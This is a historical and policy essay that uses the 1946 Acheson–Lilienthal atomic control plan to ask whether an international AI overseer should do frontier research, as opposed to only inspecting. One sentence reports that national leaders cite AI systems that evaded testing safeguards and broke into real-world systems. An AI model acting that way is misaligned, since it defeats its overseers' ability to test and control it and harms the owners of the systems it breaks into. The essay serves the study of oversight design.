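# Should an international control body do its own frontier research? The 1946 atomic plan and oversight of AI

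## The 1946 plan for atomic control and the question it raises for AI

The US State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy, in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its formal title is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The popular name comes from Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State who supervised the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group that wrote it. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own the world's uranium, run every plant able to make material for a bomb, license the rest of the industry and do its own research. It argued that the agency could police the field only if it worked at the front of it. Governments never created the agency, but the argument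 matters again because they are now discussing an international body that would check whether states or companies keep to agreed limits on AI, and there is a dispute over whether that body should do frontier research itself.

### Why the United States sought international control

On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration in favor of international control. They gave three reasons: atomic weapons were more destructive than anything known before, no adequate military defense against them existed, and no single country could keep a monopoly. Barnard and colleagues thought the third reason was the most controversial. Some Americans believed that no one else could match the know-how and industry behind the bomb. But the consultants pointed out that competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings, and that the industry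 required was the same industry countries were building anyway to raise their standard of living.

In a memorandum of September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, estimated that the British and American lead would last three or four years at most, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. They saw security only in agreements that would prevent secret research and surprise attack. Their estimate was about right, as the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The consultants added that a country reluctant to strike first would be at a disadvantage once several countries had a weapon so well suited to surprise, so the American position was stronger in 1946 than it was likely to be later.

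In Moscow in December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to *Negotiating International Control*, a US Department of Energy chronology, the Soviet side surprised Byrnes by agreeing, provided that on matters of security the commission answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

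Washington still had no plan to put before it. On 7 January Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson, with Bush, Conant, the lawyer John McCloy and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. On 23 January the committee in turn appointed a board of five consultants:

- David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and development agency, who led the board
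- J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory
- Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company
- Charles Thomas, a vice president and technical director of the chemical company Monsanto
- Harry Winne, a vice president of General Electric in charge of engineering policy

The five worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and had unlimited access to the facts they needed. At first they expected only to list alternatives and their weaknesses, and they were surprised to end up unanimous. The central idea seems to have been Oppenheimer's. The Department of Energy credits him with leading the board to it, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos, names him as the report's primary author. Acheson's committee sent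 the text to Byrnes on 17 March with a warm endorsement. Byrnes released it as a basis for public discussion and was careful not to call it policy.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would have done

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a self-sustaining chain reaction, and uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain one. Less than one percent of mined uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. A bomb-maker must therefore either separate out that isotope in a very large enrichment plant or put the uranium in a reactor, which converts some of the rest into plutonium, a second bomb material. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield an explosive, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process.

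Every way of making a bomb started with mined uranium, and the consultants built their plan on that fact. They conceded that control would be much harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems for a weapon-maker: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium of sufficient quality and quantity, or making the weapon. Only the Authority would be allowed to carry out dangerous activities, while nations and companies could carry out the rest.

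The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, and keep the stockpiles. Its geologists would keep surveying for new deposits, with a right to return to any region as knowledge changed. It would also build and operate the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors. It would spread these plants, reactors, and their stockpiles among countries so that no nation had to fear the advantage a neighbor would gain by turning aggressive.

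The licensed sector was meant to be large. It covered radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and eventually power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with a substance that makes it unusable in bombs until the substance is removed. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out, which gave its staff a reason to visit. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. Because better methods might one day make denatured material usable in weapons, they wanted the Authority to keep re-examining which activities were safe.

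That re-examination was one purpose of the Authority's research. Its scientists would study ores, reactor designs, power generation and atomic explosives, while universities and firms could still research everything except explosives. The plan also included inspection, but in a subordinate role, because the board had concluded that an agency that only inspected would fail.

All this would happen in stages, starting with raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the plan left the date to the government. The United States would also share its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, needed just to discuss the plan, might save as much as a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb.

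### From Baruch's speech to the deadlock

On the day Acheson's committee forwarded the report, Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch disliked inheriting a plan that was already public, but after months of argument he adopted most of it. His main change was to add fixed penalties for violations, which no country could veto. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented the revised plan, since known as the Baruch Plan, on 14 June 1946.

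Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order of the American one. States would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would wait until it took effect to consider how to make sure everyone observed it. The veto would stay. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could verify what the Soviet Union was doing, whereas under the American plan the Soviet Union would have had to accept international control while the United States still had its arsenal.

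Neither government changed its position much after that. The commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and sent its first report to the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Council returned the problem to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and admitted a stalemate in its third, on 7 May 1948. The General Assembly pressed for more talks, but they stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device.

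*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about later technologies, calls the plan's failure overdetermined because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had itself given up hope of agreement. Wu puts more weight on American conduct, particularly relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. On either account, the plan failed in negotiation. Nobody ever ran an agency like the Authority, so the episode offers no direct evidence on whether one would have worked.

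### The question for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company or institution that trains such models. Training them takes very large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure compute in arithmetic operations.

As of early December 2026, no worldwide body has the power to inspect what frontier labs do. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, and on its opening day the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

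Several governments want stronger oversight of AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, a group of national leaders and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported the next day that 21 countries supported it, not including the United States or China. The first signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its text, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves oversight to national authorities, with independent outside evaluation. Two weeks later, according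 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the UN Secretary-General asked states to agree on a framework within a year and establish credible, independent oversight. Nobody has yet settled what kind of body would provide that oversight or how much it would need to know.

One answer, modeled on the 1946 plan, is to give the overseer a research mandate, which is a duty or right in its charter to do its own research in the field it controls. The overseer would use this mandate to work on frontier models.

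Another is an inspection-only agency, which checks the work of others without developing the technology itself, and relies on states, companies and outside scientists for much of what it knows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority, and notes that all IAEA inspectors must train on measuring instruments at Los Alamos, a laboratory belonging to a nuclear-armed state.

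Others would restrict the research itself and have the overseer do little of its own. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have called for a worldwide halt, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Neither demand includes a design for an agency, but if a limit held, the overseer enforcing it would have fewer new developments to keep up with.

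The 1946 plan can guide this choice only as far as the two cases are alike. Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences, two of which bear directly on the Authority's design. States funded and controlled atomic work in its first decades, whereas private companies do most AI development. The 1946 agency would also have taken over mines and a few government plants with little commercial business, while an AI agency would be taking over or investigating companies whose products are already used around the world.

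The other difference is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the nuclear supply chain easier to control without disrupting much other industry. Compute comes closest, and the UN panel warns that a handful of companies and countries hold it, according to *UN Chief* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. But the same computers have many ordinary uses, and once a model exists, anyone who has the file can copy it. The belief that uranium was scarce was also partly mistaken. Summerscales recounts that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that owning all the mines was no longer workable.

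Some of the remaining contrasts make agreement on AI look harder. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb did, while in 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe still described the accident risks of AI as subtle and dependent on theory. That gap has narrowed, since the leaders who signed the September call cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems, though nothing on the scale of Hiroshima has happened. Additional nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and no similar limit is in sight for AI. Other contrasts make agreement look easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 were less locked into zero-sum rivalry than the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and better informed about one another. They chose the atomic case despite these differences, partly because it too involved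 national competition and a complex, fast-changing science. The speed of that change was one of the consultants' reasons for wanting an overseer with its own laboratories.

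## Why the 1946 report rejected an agency that only inspects

The consultants admit in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that they were at first preoccupied with making inspection work, as were most people who had thought seriously about controlling the bomb, and that they gradually gave it up because of the technical facts. They rejected a particular scheme, in which nations would promise not to make atomic weapons but would keep their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and an international agency would send inspectors to check that they kept the promise. They thought this offered "no prospect of security".

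The consultants still wanted inspection, which the first chapter of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls a vital component of any system of control. They looked for other measures that would reduce the inspectors' job to a manageable size. According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves, worried that the consultants had played down the need for inspection and described it too negatively. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the tone of the final text stayed negative.

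Much of the technical case came from a committee of experts that the wartime bomb project had set up to study inspection. Its ten members included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison, and its chairman was the chemical engineer Manson Benedict. The consultants concluded from working with this committee that every stage between ore and weapon needed some control, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. This would take a large and varied technical staff, and the controlling agency would have to do its own research and development and know as much about each operation as the people running it. The consultants judged that an organization with inspection as its only tool could not meet these conditions, and they called this judgment decisive.

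### The argument from knowledge

The reasoning behind that judgment is spread over several chapters. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Atomic technology changes quickly, and inspectors cannot look for a method they have never heard of.
2. The agency must therefore be at least as inventive and as well informed as anyone trying to evade it.
3. Only people who do development work have that kind of knowledge.
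4. Such people will not join an organization that only polices, or will not stay in it.
5. Development and control must therefore belong to the same agency.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report best illustrates the danger from unfamiliar methods with the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. These plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, so an inspector could look for those two signs. The report's consultants thought this would probably always be true of enrichment, but they pointed out that it was "not a law of nature". If somebody found a compact method, inspectors trained to look for plants like Oak Ridge might walk past the new plant without recognizing it. A government that wanted to cheat would try to hide the discovery as well as the plant.

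This part of the argument holds up well, and the consultants' own plan illustrates the problem. They were willing to leave some power reactors in national hands because they believed denatured fuel would be very hard to turn into weapons. A year later, in testimony to a committee of the UN commission, *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (1947), Oppenheimer conceded that denaturing would be of some use, but that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any American colleague could tell how much. Wu found in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice. An agency that trusted the 1946 list of safe activities without running its own tests might have licensed reactors on a false assumption. But testing whether denatured fuel can explode is a fairly narrow job, and an agency could do it without leading the whole field.

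The demand that the agency be as inventive as any evader is much stronger than the first step and doesn't follow from it. A government building a secret bomb has to succeed at every stage from the mine to the finished weapon, while the agency only has to notice one of them. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report makes almost the same point elsewhere, arguing that a secret program large enough to be a threat would be too vast to hide. A country with a new enrichment process would still have needed uranium, and an inspector who knew nothing about the process could have found the mine. Oppenheimer relied on the same point in 1947, when he said that a competent agency would know where the nuclear fuel was and what was happening to it, and that controls on physical material were enforceable if anything was.

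The consultants wanted the agency to be the first to know of any technical advance. Yet the Acheson–Lilienthal Report estimated that a country that seized the Authority's plants would still need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. An agency that heard of a new method three months late would usually have had time to respond, unless the method cut that year to a few weeks. So this part of the argument shows only that the agency has to learn about dangerous new methods soon enough for other countries to act.

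The consultants explain only briefly why the agency must do the work itself. They say that unless it designed and ran reactors, or explored for ore, its staff would lack "the power of knowledge or the sensitivity to new developments" that the job required. They cite no case of capable outsiders who failed to understand a technology. Oppenheimer gave a better reason in his testimony. He told the committee that it is very hard to give away a secret, because these techniques are complex and someone has to work at explaining them week after week. If he is right, inspectors will not become experts by reading reports and touring plants.

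It also means that people can learn the techniques from others, given enough time and contact. Oppenheimer wanted the agency to systematically educate outside scientists in the field. The consultants, most of them executives, had learned enough in a few weeks to design a control plan, and in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report they tell politicians that other laymen could do the same with expert help. Spotting a disguised process on a factory floor is harder than judging a plan, and an agency would want people with recent practical experience to do it. It could hire them from national laboratories and replace them as their knowledge went out of date. Running its own laboratories is another way to keep them current, and probably a better one if national laboratories are unwilling to let their people go.

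### Who would want to be an inspector

The consultants argued most passionately that an agency that only inspects would struggle to recruit good people. They thought the work would be largely auditing, policing and looking for evidence of bad faith, which would give inspectors a "pathetically inadequate" motive. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report suggests that such work might attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads. Airlines, by contrast, attracted good young people because the industry was growing and recruits could grow with it. The consultants thought an agency that developed atomic power and medicine as well as preventing war would have the same appeal. Governments could not suppress the desire for knowledge by policing it, so the consultants proposed to use it for enforcement, much as a jiu-jitsu wrestler uses an opponent's force.

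They offer only these comparisons, and no evidence about who would take such jobs. Still, the premise is plausible for scientists, the people the agency most needed to hire. Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, conceded that the peaceful benefits were too distant to excite hungry, war-damaged countries, but he thought professional scientists were already enthusiastic about them.

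In his 1947 testimony, Oppenheimer guessed that the proposed agency's development work, once flourishing, might occupy about ten percent of the world's physicists and chemists and five percent of its chemical and mining engineers. No organization could hire on that scale and take only the best. He also warned against mixing free scientific inquiry with planned development in the same laboratory, because scientists and engineers look down on each other and the laboratory soon becomes "all one thing or all the other". When Enrico Fermi came to Los Alamos, he was somewhat horrified to find that people there were interested in developing weapons.

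Oppenheimer was talking about engineers, but inspection is even further from research than engineering is, and scientists who joined for the research might have treated it as a chore to avoid. The consultants show that a research program would help the agency recruit good scientists, but not that those scientists would do inspections.

The consultants also wanted to join development and control because whoever builds a plant can make it easy to check. The Authority could leave an ore deposit in the ground if it would be hard to audit, choose the enrichment method that was easiest to monitor, and avoid sites where local politics would make control difficult. An inspector who arrives after construction has lost this advantage. But an agency can get part of it by approving other people's designs, as the consultants proposed for national reactors.

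Combining the functions also leaves open who would check the Authority. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it roughly as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversee American agencies. That body would have had no laboratories, so if ignorance disqualifies an inspector, it would presumably disqualify that body too. For this check, the consultants had to rely on an international staff, openness, and spreading the plants among countries so that no country would gain by seizing them.

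### The diffusion plant and its 300 inspectors

The consultants estimated that a single diffusion plant under national operation would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion.

A diffusion plant enriches uranium by turning it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumping the gas through barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, so the lighter ones move faster and get through more often. At the same temperature, their speeds differ by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043, so one pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. To get from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235, the ratio has to rise about 1,240-fold. Even in theory that takes ln 1,240 ÷ ln 1.0043, or roughly 1,700 passes, and a working plant needs more.

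The designers had to calculate how many stages they needed, how much barrier, and how much gas to circulate. According to *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, a chapter of the official American account of the bomb project, Manson Benedict's studies were the basis for the design of the large plant. Benedict also chaired the committee on inspection. The consultants don't say who produced the figure of 300, but they were getting advice from someone who knew in detail how such a plant worked.

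Checking an enrichment plant from outside is difficult because it holds so much uranium, at many different levels of enrichment. Inspectors would normally use a material balance, which compares what went in with what came out and what remains. If the measurements are off by more than the amount needed for a bomb, someone could steal that amount without the theft showing up in the balance. The United Nations (1946) commission on atomic energy examined the problem stage by stage for its first report. It found inspection adequate at mines and refineries, provided that inspectors had unrestricted access and could do their own weighing and analysis. At enrichment plants, it found that nobody could yet rely on the material balance. It wanted the international agency to appoint the managers of these plants, even if measurements became much better, because the plants were so dangerous.

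The 300 inspectors would have checked accounts and instruments, as well as individuals of any rank. They would also have had to track where scientists and technologists worked, and probably students too. Firms would have accused them of prying into industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and they thought the hostility would wear down the inspectors' morale and loyalty.

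The estimate is good evidence that inspection would have been intrusive and would have needed many people. It has less to do with research than it might seem, because even brilliant inventors would have struggled to inspect a diffusion plant where measurements were poor and theft was easy to hide. Research on better instruments would have helped, but so would having the agency's own staff run the plant, which is management rather than research.

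### The researcher as inspector

The consultants proposed instead to make inspection a by-product of scientific contact. Suppose a laboratory wanted a small research reactor. Its government would send the design to the Authority, which would approve it, suggest improvements, grant a license and lease the denatured fuel. From time to time the Authority would send its own researchers to the laboratory in what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls "the dual role of research workers and inspectors". The visitors could discuss experiments and help with problems, and in doing so would learn how the reactor was running and what the laboratory was working on.

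Visits to power reactors would be more frequent. The visitors would come from the Authority's engineering or development branches, and their main purpose might well be to give the operators technical advice. The license and the lease would give them the right to enter. The consultants expected them to know far more than the people they were inspecting, and thought this indirect inspection would work far better than a direct attempt. A laboratory would have reason to prefer a visit from an expert who could help over a police visit that implied suspicion.

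But the visits would cover only places that had asked for a license. If the Authority suspected a secret plant, the consultants imagined that it would present its evidence to something like the International Court of Justice, which could then ask the country to let investigators in. They acknowledged that this raised many unanswered questions. They did not discuss whether scientists would talk freely to a colleague whose job included reporting on them.

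The 1946 consultants designed visits by the Authority's researchers for the safest part of the field. They thought minimal inspection would be enough for licensed research reactors, which could not make enough material for a bomb. The Authority would run the dangerous plants itself, so there would be no foreign operators to visit. An AI overseer that sent researchers into frontier labs would use such visits for the kind of work the consultants refused to leave to anyone but the Authority.

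### Rivalry and the "red light"

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report makes two other arguments that people often merge with the argument from knowledge. One is about national rivalry. Even if every country signed the treaty sincerely, each would suspect that a neighbor's reactors might be serving a weapons program, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret program of its own. Competition for uranium would make things worse. The report calls these rivalries "the heart of the difficulty" and says that no police system could withstand them, however ingenious or technically competent. Taken literally, this means that even well-informed inspectors would fail. The report therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether.

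The other argument is that inspectors have less to prove if only the international agency may mine uranium. Finding any other mine is then enough to show a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls this a "red light". If countries may also mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. The same goes for reactors that make plutonium. Finding an operation that should not exist is far easier than showing that a legal one is serving an illegal purpose, and it gives other countries earlier warning.

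The consultants give the argument from knowledge less weight than the political one. After making the case about rivalry, they introduce it as "an additional reason and a very practical one" for putting development and control together. They also say their objections to inspection were primarily political, social and organizational. Wu makes a similar division, putting the need for expert staff among the technological arguments and the difficulty of recruiting them among the organizational ones.

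The three arguments support different institutions. The argument about rivalry, taken alone, supports an international monopoly, which might do very little research. The "red light" argument supports a clear prohibition and enough surveillance to notice violations. Only the argument from knowledge supports a research mandate. The "red light" makes research less necessary, since an inspector can recognize an unauthorized uranium mine without understanding the latest reactor. But research is needed when the list of forbidden activities has to change, because if somebody learned to make a bomb from an unlisted material, using that material would not trigger the "red light".

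### Firm anchor points and a moving line

One chapter of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report seems to contradict the claim that the agency must lead. In it, the consultants rejected the argument, made by some people in 1946, that atomic science was changing too fast for any lasting agreement. One senior official had reportedly predicted that it would soon be possible to extract atomic energy from clay. The consultants wrote that enough was already known to design a system of control, because there were "firm anchor points" throughout the field. Scientists knew that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium, and that making bombs took a vast industrial effort. If those facts were so secure, it is not obvious why the agency had to keep up with every new development.

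The consultants' distinction in the same chapter between basic discoveries and ingenious applications of known facts best reconciles the two claims. They thought basic discoveries were unlikely to affect the release of atomic energy, but new applications were much more likely to. For instance, they expected people to find cheaper and simpler ways to make bomb material. So the anchor points were enough to write a treaty, but the agency needed research to keep it up to date. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report asks only for arrangements that would probably remain valid for "the next decade or two" and could be adjusted later. It also warns that the line between safe and dangerous activities will not stay fixed, and that an agency unable to re-examine that line cannot deserve confidence.

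Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that the agency had to be at the front in engineering but could leave most of physics to universities. He compared fundamental physics's role in atomic energy to quantum theory's role in organic chemistry, where a chemist needs the theory to understand the subject fully but can make TNT without it. He therefore gave the agency primary responsibility for reactors, fuel production, raw materials, safety problems and the understanding of explosives. It might usefully build a large particle accelerator for other scientists, but as a kindness rather than as part of its essential work.

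The consultants wrote in 1946 that nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. Oppenheimer was more careful in 1947. He said that every scheme he had heard was unsound, but that no law of nature ruled it out, so the agency should be free to investigate any scheme that looked promising. The proposal to let the Authority study explosives rested on this kind of uncertainty. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952, and an agency relying on the consultants' forecast would have missed a huge increase in the power of weapons. But a hydrogen bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, and therefore uranium or plutonium, so controls on uranium would still have worked against it.

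This reading makes the consultants consistent, but it means they can claim less. The agency needs only enough competence to notice when the line has moved and to redraw it, which is much less than being the most inventive organization in the field.

### Where the Authority's lead would have come from

The consultants were confident that the Authority would be the best-informed organization in the world, but they did not expect it to get there by doing better research than everyone else. Their plan barred nations from all the dangerous work, including research on explosives, so the Authority would have had no legal competitors in that work and would almost certainly have led it.

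According to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the Authority would know more about uranium geology than any nation, because it would survey deposits all over the world and there would be "no lawful rivalry" for them. Its inspectors would know more than the people they visited, because the Authority would have learned the field by running the main operations itself. A country working in secret would have to do without large plants, open recruitment or free discussion with foreign scientists.

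The Authority would also have inherited its lead from the United States, which was well ahead of everyone else in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report says that American knowledge and practical skill, and to some extent American installations, must ultimately pass to the Authority. The Authority would have begun with the results of the wartime project and would then have been the only organization allowed to continue the most dangerous parts of it.

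The consultants wanted plenty of competition outside the Authority's monopoly. They said the Authority should encourage universities and companies, partly to keep itself from becoming inbred and bureaucratic. In 1947 Oppenheimer wanted a monopoly in only two fields, explosives and reactor work involving large amounts of potentially explosive material, with radioactive poisons as a possible third. In all other fields the agency would work alongside others, and he asked for "complete and absolute openness" between its laboratories and theirs so that it would hear about discoveries made elsewhere. In those fields the plan already depended on access to other people's knowledge instead of a lead over them.

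### What remains if rivals keep working

Without the monopoly, the inspectors' problem gets worse, because several organizations are inventing new methods at once and the overseer has more to keep track of. The overseer also loses the means by which the consultants hoped to solve the problem. It has no inherited lead and no protection from competitors, and the scientists it wants can do the same research at a rival institution without having to inspect anyone. A large research program elsewhere is no longer a warning sign in itself, because it is legal.

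The consultants would not have regarded such an overseer as a version of their plan. They write in a chapter summary of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that if nations or their citizens carry on intrinsically dangerous activities, the chances of safeguarding the future seem "hopeless". They intended a research laboratory to help an agency that already controlled the dangerous work, and never suggested that the laboratory could make up for a lack of control.

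An AI overseer today would have to gain a lead over companies that already have the staff and the compute, unless governments first gave it the exclusive right to develop frontier models. Zaidi and Dafoe expected private companies to go on advancing AI whatever governments did, and noted that the barriers to entry are lower than they were for atomic technology. The 1946 report is weak support for the idea that an overseer could gain that lead, since the consultants never had to explain how an agency would overtake such competitors.

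The consultants' other points still apply. Inspectors will miss methods they do not understand, and somebody has to keep revising the list of what is dangerous. People with practical experience are more useful than auditors, and laboratories may welcome them more readily. The consultants also said that the controlling agency must know as much about an operation as its operators do. When other people run the operation, that depends mostly on access, including the right to see unpublished work and to question the people doing it. Having its own research program would help an overseer understand what it saw, but would not give it that access.

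Oppenheimer came close to saying that openness could replace much of the 1946 design. In 1948 he wrote that modest inspection schemes were likely to increase suspicion between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he saw little hope in them. But he attributed this partly to the Soviet habit of secrecy and police control. With a more open rival, he thought, "less radical steps of internationalization" might have seemed adequate. The Soviet Union presented its own control proposal at the UN in 1947. Writing in the IAEA Bulletin in 1986, a former scientific adviser to the French delegation found it very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states keep their own nuclear industries and most of them accept international inspection.

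## The proposed mandate to study atomic explosives

Atomic explosives were the only subject that the Atomic Development Authority alone would have studied, so an agency created to eliminate atomic bombs would have continued to research how to make them. The consultants gave their reasons in a few sentences. Over the next eighteen months, Baruch, Oppenheimer and the majority on the UN commission each proposed a different version of the mandate, differing over how much dangerous work an overseer must do itself and how much it can forbid others to do.

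### What the research was for

The consultants thought important discoveries about explosives might still lie ahead. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said the research might have peaceful by-products, but that these were not its main purpose. The Authority needed the research to decide where dangerous activities ended and safe ones began. If other materials turned out to be usable in dangerous ways, it was important that the Authority "should be the first to know", so that safeguards could cover them.

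Denatured fuel shows why the control body would need to study explosives in particular. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report conceded that more ingenious explosive methods might make such fuel usable in bombs, though it called this doubtful. A reactor engineer could say how much plutonium a reactor held, but finding out whether a cleverer bomb could use that plutonium in denatured form required research on bombs.

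The search for new materials was more open-ended. The United Nations commission's scientists treated uranium and thorium as the only raw materials for nuclear fuel, but they added "as far as we know". An agency that accepted this as settled might have spent years guarding uranium and thorium mines while somebody learned to make nuclear fuel from other materials.

The Authority would have needed the power to cancel licenses as well as the ability to discover dangers first. If it had discovered that the fuel in a licensed type of power reactor could explode after all, it would have had to take the fuel back from countries that by then depended on the electricity. Without the power to cancel their licenses, it would have had to negotiate, even though it understood the danger. The consultants listed this problem among their unsolved questions of policy, asking how the Authority could withdraw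 an activity from national hands once a discovery showed it to be dangerous. They thought the difficulty manageable and did not pursue it further.

### From a task to an exclusive right

The consultants described research on explosives as "one of the important things that the Authority will have to do". They wrote this in a passage mainly about encouraging research by nations and private bodies, and did not reserve explosives research for the Authority there. The exclusion of others followed from another part of the plan, which classed making weapons as dangerous and barred nations from it.

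In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch explicitly proposed giving the Authority the "sole and exclusive right to conduct research in the field of atomic explosives". Nations and their citizens could do other atomic research under license. He repeated the consultants' argument about the dividing line almost word for word and added that the research would help prevent the illicit manufacture of bombs.

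Baruch also wanted the Authority's knowledge to give it political weight. He said leadership in the field would supplement its legal authority with a "great power". The consultants had wanted the Authority to be well informed so that it would judge correctly, and publishing its findings would do little to harm that aim. Baruch did not propose secrecy, but an agency that draws power from knowing more than others has a reason to keep its findings to itself.

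Baruch's list of punishable violations did not explicitly include research on atomic explosives, although the Authority was to have the exclusive right to do it. The list covered having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a license or against its terms. A group of physicists who designed a bomb on paper would have infringed the Authority's exclusive right, but it is hard to say which of the listed offenses they would have committed.

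Two other changes altered the purpose of the research. Baruch told the commission that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. An agency that relies less on denatured fuel has a less urgent need to test whether the fuel can explode. Wu points out that Baruch also paid less attention than the consultants had to linking development work with inspection. Baruch still demanded that the agency lead in research, but he said less about how its knowledge would reach the inspectors.

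### Oppenheimer before the UN commission

Oppenheimer gave the fullest account of the research when he testified to the commission's control committee on 29 April 1947. He had read seven working papers, including American, British and French ones, and found a good deal of agreement among them. He warned that any forecast of what research would produce was misleading unless it came with an admission that nobody knew.

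Oppenheimer said he had listed six fields of work. The printed testimony does not number them all, but counting nuclear fuel separately from power gives six.

| Field | What Oppenheimer expected from it | The agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers, radiation and neutron beams | Scientific results very soon | Facilitative: provide small reactors for others to use |
| Power from reactors | Usable electricity within five years, and a substantial addition to the world's supply in 30 to 50 | Primary, with a monopoly where the work uses large amounts of potentially explosive material |
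| Production of nuclear fuel | Slow growth, at a pace set by physics | Primary |
| Fundamental physics | No practical result that he would predict | Secondary |
| Atomic explosives | Perhaps nothing to do for a decade | Primary, with a monopoly |
| Control and safety | Tests of denaturing and of ways to detect secret activity | Primary |

A primary responsibility was one the agency had to meet to do the rest of its job. The agency had to make sure the work got done and do some of it in its own laboratories. There would be perhaps half a dozen of these, all large and more like industrial or wartime laboratories than universities. Oppenheimer stressed that a primary responsibility did not mean keeping others out.

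Facilitative work meant supplying equipment to outsiders. The agency would ensure that small reactors existed wherever people could use them, but it did not have to operate them. Any competent scientist could irradiate a sample, provided it would not "blow the place up". Secondary work was research the agency might support because it was a good thing, in fields where the agency's success did not depend on the result.

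Much of what he listed under control and safety had little to do with building anything. He wanted the agency to find out whether radioactivity from a secret plant could reveal it, and whether simple methods could reliably detect an atomic explosion in a remote area. An agency that only carried out inspections would need the same answers. His demand for a research agency is therefore broader than the demand for one that studies bombs, and someone could accept the first but reject the second.

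#### Learning what is possible and improving weapons

Oppenheimer defended the study of atomic explosives because he thought that even a peaceful world might need to know which materials could explode, which ways of assembling them would work, and what happened inside an explosion. He argued that nobody could trust a system of security that left questions unanswered when experiments could answer them. But he saw only warlike reasons to work on delivering bombs, fusing them, or making small savings in the material they used. He also mentioned blasting and weather control as possible peaceful uses, which he did not find very promising but did not want to rule out.

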